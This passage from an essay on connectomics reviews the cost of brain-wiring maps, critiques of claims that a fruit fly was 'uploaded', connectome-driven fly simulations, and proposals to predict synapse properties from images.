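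Wiring data comes from dead tissue. Researchers fix the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, and usually stain it with a heavy metal that makes the cells' outer membranes visible. They then photograph it in layers tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some teams cut the tissue into slices, collect them on tape and photograph them one by one. Others photograph the face of a block of tissue, shave off a layer and photograph the newly exposed face.

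Researchers map the wiring with electron microscopes because ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve details much smaller than 200 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Each point in the three-dimensional image represents a cube of tissue 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, an image of a whole mouse brain contains about 500 million billion points. Twenty of the fastest microscopes, each scanning with 91 electron beams at once, would need to run continuously for about four years to image the brain.

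Computers then align the images and segment them, which means deciding which points belong to the same cell. One successful approach, the flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches the neuron's boundary. Before such programs existed, people traced neurons by hand, which took an average of about 11 hours per neuron in one early fly project.

Finally, people proofread the result. They look for split errors, where the program has cut one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined two neurons together. Programs make few mistakes per image, but one millimetre of axon crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. A program that made one mistake every 10,000 images would still make about five in that millimetre. A single bad merge can assign all of one neuron's connections to another.

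Larger and more branched neurons take much longer to proofread. Schons estimates 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 40 hours for a pyramidal cell in a mouse's cortex, which has long and highly branched fibres, and that covers only the part of the axon near the cell body. Microscopes can run day and night, and more computers can speed up segmentation, but until recently the only way to proofread faster was to hire more people.

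### From one worm to two flies

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. It took about a decade and cost around $16,500 a neuron in today's money, or about $5 million for the whole worm. By 2021, another group had mapped eight worms in two years, a fortyfold speed-up according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). Recent mapping of larval zebrafish costs about $100 a neuron.

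The cheaper methods have worked on the fruit fly. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, maps about 160,000 neurons in one female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. Earlier maps covered the brain and nerve cord separately, in different flies. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, who worked on the new map, told The Transmitter that the earlier ones were "kind of a brain in a vat" (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

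A map of a male fruit fly's neurons followed in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map, which has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took Google and the Janelia Research Campus ten years to make together.

The female map came from 7,010 slices, and 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years correcting it. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 29 minutes a neuron, close to Schons's figure.

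Neither map is strictly complete. Both lack the lamina, the first stage of processing behind the fly's eyes, which limits the tracing of circuits "from eyes to legs" that UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes. In the female, researchers have identified the neurons on both sides of only 18% of the synapses that their program detected. They know the sending neuron for 74% of these synapses but the receiving neuron for only 23%, probably because the receiving ends are often fine twigs that the program has not yet attached to a cell. The program also missed about 22% of synapses in tests.

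These gaps do limited damage because connected neurons often share several synapses, so researchers can detect a strong connection even if they miss most of its synapses. The relative strengths of connections between cell types also agreed closely with those in earlier fly maps. The objection that nobody has the fly's wiring diagram is largely solved for researchers asking which types of neuron influence which, but not for those who need every synapse of one particular fly.

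### What a mouse brain would cost

The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the whole brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and researchers have fully proofread fewer than 2% of the neurons.

*Scaling up connectomics*, published in 2023 by the British charitable foundation Wellcome, estimates that mapping the whole brain would take up to 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. The proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. That is slightly too high on Payne's own figures, which add $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images and so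 bring the share to about 86% at the low end of the range and 95% at the high end.

A simpler method is to multiply the mouse's 70 million neurons by a cost per neuron.

| Cost per neuron | Source of the figure | Cost of a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome | $1.2 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents | $70 billion |
| $100 | Recent zebrafish work | $7 billion |
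| $10 | Schons's target for an affordable mouse | $700 million |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $70 million |

Mapping a neuron costs more in a mouse than in a fly, although the table uses the same cost per neuron for every animal. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but, on Payne's figures, about 6,500 times the volume, so there is 13 times as much tissue to image and check per neuron. If cost rose in proportion to volume, a neuron that costs $100 to map in a fly would cost $1,300 in a mouse, and the whole mouse brain would cost about $90 billion.

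Wellcome's much lower estimate implies that a mouse neuron takes about three hours to proofread on average, not 40. This could be right, because the 40-hour figure is for one of the hardest kinds of cell, and many neurons are smaller and simpler. But nobody has proofread enough of a mouse brain to know the average. The figure of $100 a neuron comes from fish, so its match with the bottom of Wellcome's range is partly a coincidence.

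The projection of $1 a neuron by 2030 comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' work. The cost took nearly 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. To fall from $100 to $1 between 2024 and 2030, it would have to halve every 11 months, which could happen only if something removed most of the human labour.

### Taking people out of the proofreading

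The strongest candidate is PATHFINDER, an AI system that Google released in 2025. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of neurons. A second program, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then assesses whether a larger stretch of each proposed neuron has a plausible shape. On high-quality images, this let a proofreader get through 84 times as much tissue.

An 84-fold saving would cut Wellcome's estimate for proofreading from $7–21 billion to about $80–250 million. The other $1.1 billion, for imaging, alignment and segmentation, would remain, so the whole project would cost roughly $1.2–1.4 billion, between a seventh and a sixteenth of the original estimate. It is not yet clear how well the method works on ordinary images and in other parts of the brain. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain, who work on these systems at Google, wrote that even a fly brain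 still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

Schons nevertheless thinks that mapping a whole mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions". Reaching these figures requires the other steps to become cheaper too, and expansion microscopy could help. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, like the absorbent material in a nappy, and expands the tissue to many times its original size. Synapses then become large enough to see with light microscopes, which cost far less than electron microscopes. Fluorescent labels can also show which proteins a synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly can't.

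A group led by Tavakoli used this approach in 2025 to reconstruct pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as the best electron-microscope methods. Their standard microscope imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, though faster optics already exist.

E11 Bio, the non-profit research organisation where Payne works, combines expansion with protein barcodes. A virus carries genes into the neurons, and each neuron then makes its own random combination of marker proteins. With 18 markers there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. If a damaged slice interrupts an axon, a program can find the same combination on the other side and rejoin the pieces. Payne predicted in December 2024 that the method could deliver a whole mouse connectome within five years at a hundredth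 of the cost. This is a developer's forecast about its own product, and delivering the genes is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a recent virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells, and a neuron without a barcode still needs tracing in the usual way.

Publicly funded plans are more modest. The US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The Allen Institute leads one of the centres involved. Wellcome recommended a timetable of 10 to 15 years from 2023, which is closer to these dates than to Payne's.

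Mapping a whole human brain is not yet feasible. At current speeds, imaging one within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Forrest Collman, who worked on the map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, told The New York Times (2025) that a human map was outside the range of what is possible and that "we are not going there anytime soon."

### How long until someone records a human brain?

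In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording looked at how many neurons researchers had been able to record at the same time since the 1950s. They found that the number had doubled about every seven years. The calculation for a human brain follows directly. Going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion takes

log₂(86,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 26.4 doublings

which at seven years each comes to about 185 years.

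This number depends heavily on the inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Stevenson and Kording's study and two later ones for a doubling time of about five years, and add that optical methods have sped up progress. Researchers can already film a million neurons, so one could reasonably start from that figure.

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neurons | 185 years | 132 years |
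| 1 million neurons | 115 years | 82 years |

The estimate based on data rate is even shorter. If the rate kept growing a hundredfold every 17 years, it would take a little over 50 years to rise from today's 10 million samples a second to the 17 trillion needed for a human brain.

The same history supports estimates from about 50 to 185 years, depending on which recordings one counts. Starting from a million neurons is optimistic because those recordings are too slow to catch individual spikes, while starting from 1,000 leaves out optical methods. A more serious problem is that all these estimates assume researchers will keep finding methods that work at the next scale. The past increases came from putting more contacts on a probe and filming a wider area of tissue near the surface, and neither approach can be extended to cover a whole human brain.

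Brain tissue scatters light, so the best microscopes in use can resolve individual neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.3 millimetres. Most of a mouse brain and almost all of a human brain lie deeper than that. Recording from these regions will take a different technology, and the candidates are at an early stage. Ultrasound travels through tissue much better than light, and researchers have made proteins that reflect it differently when calcium binds to them. But those proteins take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full response, and the images do not show neighbouring neurons separately. Others have proposed scattering tiny wireless sensors through the brain, but so far these sensors work in the nerves and muscles of rodents.

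Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and call a complete recording of a human brain at this resolution "permanently out of reach". The evidence doesn't justify "permanently", which rules out any future invention that could make such a recording possible. But they are right that the past rate of doubling is no reason to expect such an invention.

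### Why wiring is advancing faster

The basic reason is that dead tissue stays still and can be imaged at any time. A team mapping wiring can divide a brain among twenty microscopes, spend five years imaging it and, with some methods, re-image a slice that came out badly. To double the speed, the team can buy twice as many microscopes. A recording of activity has to capture all the neurons at the same time, through living tissue that moves and that too much light would harm. Recording half the brain on Monday and the other half on Tuesday would not show how the halves work together, because the animal would be doing something different.

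AI has also helped more with mapping wiring than with recording activity. The main bottleneck in mapping was having people decide which pieces in the images belonged together, and they had already produced thousands of worked examples. Every neuron that someone proofreads becomes training data for the next program. In recording, programs can clean up a noisy film, but they cannot recover spikes from neurons that the microscope did not capture. Mapping methods also carry over fairly well from one species to another, although large brains cost much more to map.

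A wiring map cannot replace the missing recordings of neural activity. Jain and Lichtman point out that a purely anatomical map leaves out most of the molecules that determine how strongly a neuron responds, as well as chemicals such as dopamine that can change the behaviour of a whole circuit without visibly altering its connections. The Transmitter reports that researchers have found mismatches in both flies and worms between the anatomical connections and the measured influence of neurons on one another. Different circuits can also produce the same activity, so even with a perfect recording, researchers would have to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes to tell the circuits apart.

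The most useful data would therefore combine activity and wiring from the same animal. Teams from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish during various tasks, then preserved its brain and imaged the wiring. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expected the full connectome in 2026. By September Google had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but not yet the fully proofread map.

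In a mouse, researchers can record activity and map wiring in a cubic millimetre of cortex, but not across the whole brain. For any brain larger than about a cubic millimetre, Schons expects researchers to rely increasingly on predicting what neurons do from their wiring and molecules, using what they learn in small animals where they can measure both. He calls this approach speculative and thinks that just finding out which data it needs will take studies costing tens of millions of dollars.

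## Running a brain's wiring diagram as a working model

To turn a connectome into a working model, a programmer needs to know how strongly each synapse acts, how much input makes each neuron fire, and how the output neurons move a body. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986 but still lack most of this information, and nobody has built a convincing model of the whole animal.

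### The worm and the billion-euro brain

In the 2010s, the open-science project OpenWorm combined the worm's wiring with models of its body and of ion channels, the pores that let current into a cell. In BAAIWorm, a newer model from a Chinese group, the simulated worm's movements change what it senses. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, admires both projects given their small budgets, but calls the resulting behaviour "limited and often inaccurate". Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that more than 25 years of attempts have had little success, but argues that the task is now possible.

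Any laptop can simulate 300 neurons, so computing power was not the problem. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a discussion of why the work stalled, cites a 2014 explanation that researchers knew the worm's connections but not their strengths or the neurons' thresholds, and could not measure either in a living worm. The worm also learns by changing the strengths of its connections, in ways nobody could measure. A modeller could therefore build only a model of a generic worm, with guessed settings. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller needs a curve for each cell that relates its input to its output.

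Lack of money may explain some of the slow progress on the worm, but it cannot explain what happened to the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2009, he told a TED audience that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion to spend over a decade, pursued related goals.

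In 2015, Blue Brain published a model of about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat cortex. It later published one with 4.2 million, or about 2% of the roughly 200 million neurons that Schons gives for a rat's brain. The projects produced useful software and data, but no working model of a whole rodent or human brain. Reviewers for the journal eLife, in comments published with *The digital sphinx*, call Blue Brain a failed "mega-project" and doubt that more detail necessarily makes a model more informative.

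Blue Brain's modellers had no complete wiring diagram, so they generated most of the connections from rules. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) write that much of the project's visible output was modelling infrastructure, while measurements that could determine a model's settings remained scarce.

Computing has since advanced much further than the data on brains. A modern laptop can run a model of an insect's brain. Researchers have used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate nine million detailed neurons with 26 billion synapses, about the size of a mouse's whole cortex. Others used about 14,000 graphics processors to run a basic model with as many neurons as a human brain, 120 times slower than real time. Kurzweil was right that the hardware would arrive, but nobody knows what parameter values to use in a model of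 that size.

### Why the wiring leaves behaviour open

Most of the recent fly models use a very simple neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, with settings that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, give its equations:

τₘ · dv/dt = v₀ − v + g  and  τₛ · dg/dt = −g

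Here v is the neuron's voltage, which rests at v₀ = −52 millivolts, and g is the input from other neurons. The input fades within a few milliseconds (τₛ = 5), and the voltage follows it more slowly (τₘ = 20). If the voltage rises above −45, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it raises the input to every neuron it contacts by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if its chemical transmitter is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if the transmitter is inhibitory. With these values, a resting neuron will fire if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once.

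The model takes only the number of synapses and the type of transmitter from the connectome. It uses the same threshold and time constants for every neuron, although real neurons differ. One may respond to a steady input with a single spike and another with a long burst, depending on their ion channels. A synapse's strength also depends on where it sits on the cell, so ten synapses in one place may have a stronger effect than ten in another.

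Connectomes generally leave out electrical synapses, or gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. They also leave out the effects of dopamine and other neuromodulators, which are one reason a hungry fly and a well-fed one with the same wiring may react differently to sugar. Even a perfect model of the nervous system would need a body. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) notes that modellers often have to guess how much force a given motor command should produce, because it is hard to measure.

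Adjusting the unknown numbers until the model matches recordings of the animal's activity can still leave those numbers wrong, as Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in 2004. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Widely different settings produced virtually the same rhythm.

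Suppose one neuron gains 1 unit from each input and fires at 10, while another gains 2 units and fires at 20. Both fire after ten inputs, so recordings of their normal activity look identical. If a drug lowers both thresholds by 5, the first neuron fires after five inputs and the second after eight. A model with the wrong pair of numbers would therefore match every recording of normal activity but mispredict the drug's effect. An experiment that changed the threshold would reveal the error, but more recordings of normal activity would not.

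Still, the wiring constrains much of a model's behavior. Shiu's model of the fly brain had one free setting, the strength of each synapse. The researchers set it to 0.275 millivolts so that sugar would activate the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions.

### The "uploaded" fly

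Shiu later became head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called it "a real uploaded animal" and said it achieved 91% behavioural accuracy using only the connections, the number of synapses, their signs and the simple neuron described above. He did not explain in the announcement which behaviours Eon counted or how it scored them. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off dust, and eating.

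Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described how the demonstration worked. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, which runs for 15 milliseconds. A program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. It uses some of these neurons to steer, another to set the speed and others to trigger grooming. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

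The connectome therefore did not generate the walking, and could not have, because it covered only the brain, while the circuits that move a fly's legs are in the nerve cord. Eon's staff chose by hand how much each descending neuron should affect the body. In an account much more careful than the announcement, they described the visual system's activity as somewhat "decorative", since it hardly influenced what the fly did, and warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour.

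Some of the sharpest criticism came from supporters of brain emulation. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argued that the brain model worked as a switch for ready-made routines, since a body with its own walking program can turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a step. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as the animal's, including when the animal is at rest, and by whether it carries the memories of one individual. Eon's fly could not have passed the second test, since its synapses never change and it cannot form long-term memories.

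### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after the announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a paper describing a deliberately absurd model that connects the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly. They randomly connected 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's synapses unchanged and put an artificial neural network between its motor neurons and the fly's 42 actuators. They then used reinforcement learning to train this network by trial and error until the legs moved like those of real flies.

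The fly walked with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The trained network had learned to convert the worm's activity into fly movements, so the result is not evidence of how either animal controls its body.

eLife's editors called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more analysis and a fuller account of the methods. The most important gap was a missing control. Brunton and colleagues wrote that a randomly connected network would do the worm's job equally well, but they had not tried one. One reviewer suggested that the worm's circuits, which produce rhythmic wriggling, might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Another asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain.

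Eon had released no paper or code, so critics had to build their own model, and the sphinx was not a copy of Eon's system. The sphinx used a trained network to link brain and body, whereas Eon had set that link by hand. But in both models a trained component could produce the walking without the correct brain wiring, and Eon had shown no test with scrambled wiring. Srinivas Turaga, of the Janelia Research Campus, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might generate a walking fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu largely conceded the point, saying it was fair to call Eon's fly "not a full blown copy of a fly", and said he preferred the terms "digital twin" and "embodied model".

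The real wiring can still make a trained model better. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one controller on the fly's connectome and others on scrambled versions. In the sharpest turns, the controller with the real wiring had an average angle error of 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a network that kept the number of connections per neuron but shuffled the partners, and 125 for a random network. The fly's wiring evidently suits a fly's body. However, the shuffled network also learned to walk. Jin and colleagues treated the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, although it mostly inhibits in the fly's brain. Their best controller therefore had the wrong sign on many connections but still walked well, presumably because training compensated.

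Amateurs produced many more demonstrations after the male fly's connectome came out in September, including one in which a fly brain appeared to play the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had learned one song and could not play others.

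### What the wiring does without training

In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues tested what the wiring contributes without training the network. They ran the female fly's brain and nerve cord as a network of 172,433 neurons with Shiu's published settings. They also ran a control that kept the number and sign of every neuron's connections but shuffled which neurons it connected to. In a second study that followed in November, *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran both the female and male connectomes and used several kinds of shuffling. Muñoz Arias worked alone with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, and used only about 1,700 core-hours of computing.

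Minnick and colleagues first stimulated 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, using criteria for success they had set beforehand. A pathway had to activate its target, and stop doing so when they shuffled the wiring. Seven passed: two for taste, two for escaping an approaching object, two for steering and one for grooming with the front legs. Four more worked only partly or with help, such as background activity, and four failed.

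Some of the seven passes are stronger than others. Shiu originally set the synapse strength so that sugar would drive the feeding neuron, so the sugar test is not independent, although it used a different fly's connectome. The neuron's response to strong sugar input also differed greatly between maps, from 1.9 spikes a second in Minnick and colleagues' model to about 93 in Shiu's.

The steering tests are weaker still. They required only that stimulating a neuron on one side increase the drive to the legs on that side. That extra drive turns the simulated fly away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it, because one of these neurons shortens the strides of the legs there. The model had no background activity, so there was no leg drive for this neuron to reduce. When the researchers gave every neuron a little random input, the neuron did reduce the drive on its own side,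 but by slightly less than the threshold they had set. Only five of the 15 pathways therefore passed in a way that clearly matches the animal.

The failures are informative because they have identifiable causes. In a real fly, the giant fibre, a large neuron that triggers escape, excites the motor neuron for jumping mainly through electrical synapses. The connectome shows only the 13 chemical synapses between them, which make up 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and in the model the signal did not get through. Minnick and colleagues then added a connection on each side to replace the missing electrical synapses. The motor neuron began to respond when the added connection was as strong as 104 chemical synapses, and it responded to every spike at 208. More generally, pathways worked if they supplied at least about 2% of their target's input, which biologists can now test in living flies.

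Both studies also failed to reproduce a simple behaviour, in which a fly extends its proboscis when its feet touch sugar. Muñoz Arias traced the failure to the route from the feet to the feeding neuron, which takes three or four steps and is 20 to 500 times weaker per cell than the route from the mouth. A model that uses synapse counts as connection strengths cannot carry the signal that far.

Muñoz Arias did find successes in the legs. When the experimenter pushed a joint, the connectome's motor neurons opposed the movement. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors. Shuffling the wiring, even among neurons of the same type, weakened or eliminated most versions of the reflex. Individual legs could also produce a stepping rhythm, but only when the model used smooth firing rates instead of spikes.

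But the six legs never worked together. Neither fly could hold itself up, and both tipped over when they tried to step. In flight they lost their balance within a quarter of a second. To make them walk and fly, Muñoz Arias had to add the kind of ready-made controller that Eon had used, and the connectomes could then send it commands to turn or climb. The missing coordination may depend on neuromodulators, electrical synapses or the true strengths of the connections, or the problem may be the simulated body, and the study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

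### Too many cells for every smell

A missing detail can badly distort a model, as the sense of smell shows. In a real fly, each odour activates about 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons in a learning centre called the mushroom body. Because different odours activate different small groups, the fly can learn to avoid one smell without avoiding them all. In Minnick and colleagues' model, an odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, and two unrelated odours produced almost the same pattern. Once the activity started, it continued at nearly the same level even with no odour.

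They traced the fault to a loop between two groups of neurons that process smells before the mushroom body. In a living fly, some neurons in this loop excite others mainly through electrical synapses. The model included only their chemical synapses and treated each one as fully effective, so the two groups kept exciting each other. Another neuron should have inhibited the Kenyon cells, but the software that predicts transmitters from images had misclassified it as excitatory. Correcting that error helped less than weakening the loop.

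When the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse in the loop to 0.15 of its original value, a typical odour activated 6.8% of the Kenyon cells. They had chosen the target range before trying different values, but they still fitted 0.15 to known biology and did not get it from the connectome. They would not have known to make this change in an animal whose odour responses nobody had recorded.

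The simulated flies also learned to associate punishment with a smell only after the correction. Minnick and colleagues simulated punishment by weakening the synapses from the Kenyon cells to some of their targets while the fly smelled an odour. All 20 flies approached the source of the odour before the punishment, and none did afterwards. In the original network, however, punishment with no odour present had the same effect, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway.

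### What steered the fly to its food

Minnick and colleagues got their most striking result with odour sources placed behind walls. Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas with 32 sources in all. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with the rewired control. When the researchers disconnected the senses and replayed the recorded leg commands from a slightly turned starting position, the fly reached 2%. These flies used the original network, in which most Kenyon cells fire constantly.

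It looks like strong evidence that the fly's wiring contains a circuit for finding food. But the researchers had written the steering rule themselves. It compares the odour on the two sides and slows the legs on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the smell. As Muñoz Arias reconstructs it, the rule multiplies the stride on that side by

1 − 0.8 × e × v

where e is the size of the difference in odour between the two sides. The network supplies only v, the "valence", which measures how attractive the odour is:

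v = (spikes in favour of approach − spikes in favour of avoidance) ÷ 37.35

With the real wiring, about 103 spikes favoured approach and 50 favoured avoidance at each step, so the valence was about 1.4. If e is 0.5, the stride on the stronger side shrinks by 56%, and the fly turns sharply. With shuffled wiring, the fly still smelled the food, but the valence fell to 0.11, which shrinks the stride by only 4%, so the fly barely turns.

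Minnick and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested it. In an arena with three sources, they fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal value. The rewired fly then reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources, up from 0.10, and a fly with no mushroom body reached all three. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment from the published description and repeated the test in all nine arenas.

| Average number of 32 sources reached | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed at 1 |
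|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | not applicable |

The rebuild scored 71% with the real wiring, compared with 95% for the original. This missed the accuracy standard Muñoz Arias had set in advance, and some details of the rebuild were guesses because the description had gaps. Even so, the wiring clearly made almost no difference once the valence was fixed. With the steering rule switched off, the real connectome still produced its full valence but did no better than a random walk.

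The comparison of 95% with 18% therefore shows that the real wiring turns odour into a strong signal to approach, and that shuffling the wiring destroys this signal. It doesn't show that the wiring can steer. The 2% result shows that a fly needs feedback from its senses to find food, but that would be true whether the commands came from a connectome or a human programmer. When Muñoz Arias removed the odour rule and used the connectome's own descending neurons to steer, the fly reached only about four or five of the 32 sources, and replaying its movements with the senses off did just as well.

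These studies weaken the old objection that a wiring diagram is useless without a theory of the brain. With almost no fitting, a model built from the fly's connectome produces reflexes, feeding commands and warnings of danger. The objection still holds for behaviour that coordinates the whole body. The disagreement has also become more precise since March, because Minnick and colleagues published enough detail for someone else to rebuild their experiment within weeks and identify which part produced the result.

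### Learning the missing numbers from images

Measuring every synapse and cell in a living brain is hopeless for all but the smallest animals, so Kording and colleagues propose to predict their properties from images instead. A machine-learning system would learn to translate expansion-microscopy images, which can show how a synapse's proteins are arranged, into the numbers that a simulation needs, such as how large a voltage a synapse produces and how quickly that voltage fades. They call the system an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", after the programs that turn human-written code into instructions a computer can run.

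The compiler would produce a range of likely values for each number, because similar-looking synapses can behave differently. It would also account for conditions such as the level of a neuromodulator. To train it, researchers would stimulate a piece of living tissue, apply drugs or alter its genes, record how individual synapses and cells respond, and then preserve and image the same tissue. Once the compiler had learned how each kind of component behaves, researchers could in principle use it to model other circuits from images alone, without recording them. Imaging is getting cheaper much faster than recording.

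Some evidence suggests this could work. In some kinds of synapse, size and cell type predict a substantial part of the variation in strength, and programs can already identify many transmitters from images. Kording and colleagues also cite AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold succeeded largely because biologists had already built a large, standardised collection of known structures.

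No such collection exists for synapses. Kording and colleagues estimate that a useful one would need paired measurements from hundreds of classes and states of synapse, each under several conditions, and describe this shortage of data as the main bottleneck. The analogy with AlphaFold is also imperfect, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas a synapse's strength can depend on what happened to it a few minutes earlier. A preserved brain may keep no visible trace of that, and counting receptors does not show how many of them work. Nobody knows how much small errors in the predicted numbers might add up when millions of neurons interact.

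Several of the proposal's 25 authors have a stake in it, including Shiu of Eon, Payne of E11 Bio (which develops the imaging) and Januszewski of Google. But they list its weaknesses at length and want the community to agree on tests before anyone announces results. A compiler would have to predict the effects of drugs and stimulation that were not in its training data. A model that had merely found one of the many settings that fit the recordings would probably fail to do this.

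Kording and colleagues suggest testing the compiler first on the retina, where experimenters can control exactly what light goes in and record the spikes that come out, and where biologists already know the cell types well. If the compiler cannot produce a working model there, they accept that the programme fails. Success would not guarantee that it worked in the cortex, where cells and synapses vary much more. They also suggest returning to the worm to find out whether adding images of its molecules gives better predictions than its wiring alone. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes something similar, since researchers can already apply both molecular imaging and methods for stimulating neurons to the worm's entire nervous system.

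## Whether data and prediction amount to understanding the brain

If Kording and colleagues' compiler worked, researchers could build an accurate model of a brain from images and run it. They still wouldn't be able to explain the brain or the model, but the model would be much easier to experiment on. Whether that counts as understanding the brain depends on what people want to be able to do.

Predicting a circuit means knowing how its neurons will respond to a picture the animal has never seen. Controlling it means being able to choose a picture, or a pattern of electrical pulses, that produces a particular response. Explaining it means knowing what the circuit computes and how. People often have one of these abilities without the others. Harrell's decoder predicts his words but explains nothing about language, and doctors controlled pain with aspirin for about seventy years before anyone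 found out how it worked.

Neuroscientists often use three levels of explanation set out by David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. For an adding machine, the computational level is the problem it solves, which is addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. The implementation level is the gears or transistors that carry it out. A complete wiring diagram of a brain describes part of the implementation level, and researchers still have to work out the other two levels.

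### Neuroscience on a chip

It is hard to tell whether a method has explained a brain correctly, because nobody knows the right answer to check it against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. An almost identical version ran the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome, or wiring diagram. They simulated the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

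The researchers knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic, saves the result, and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods led to this description.

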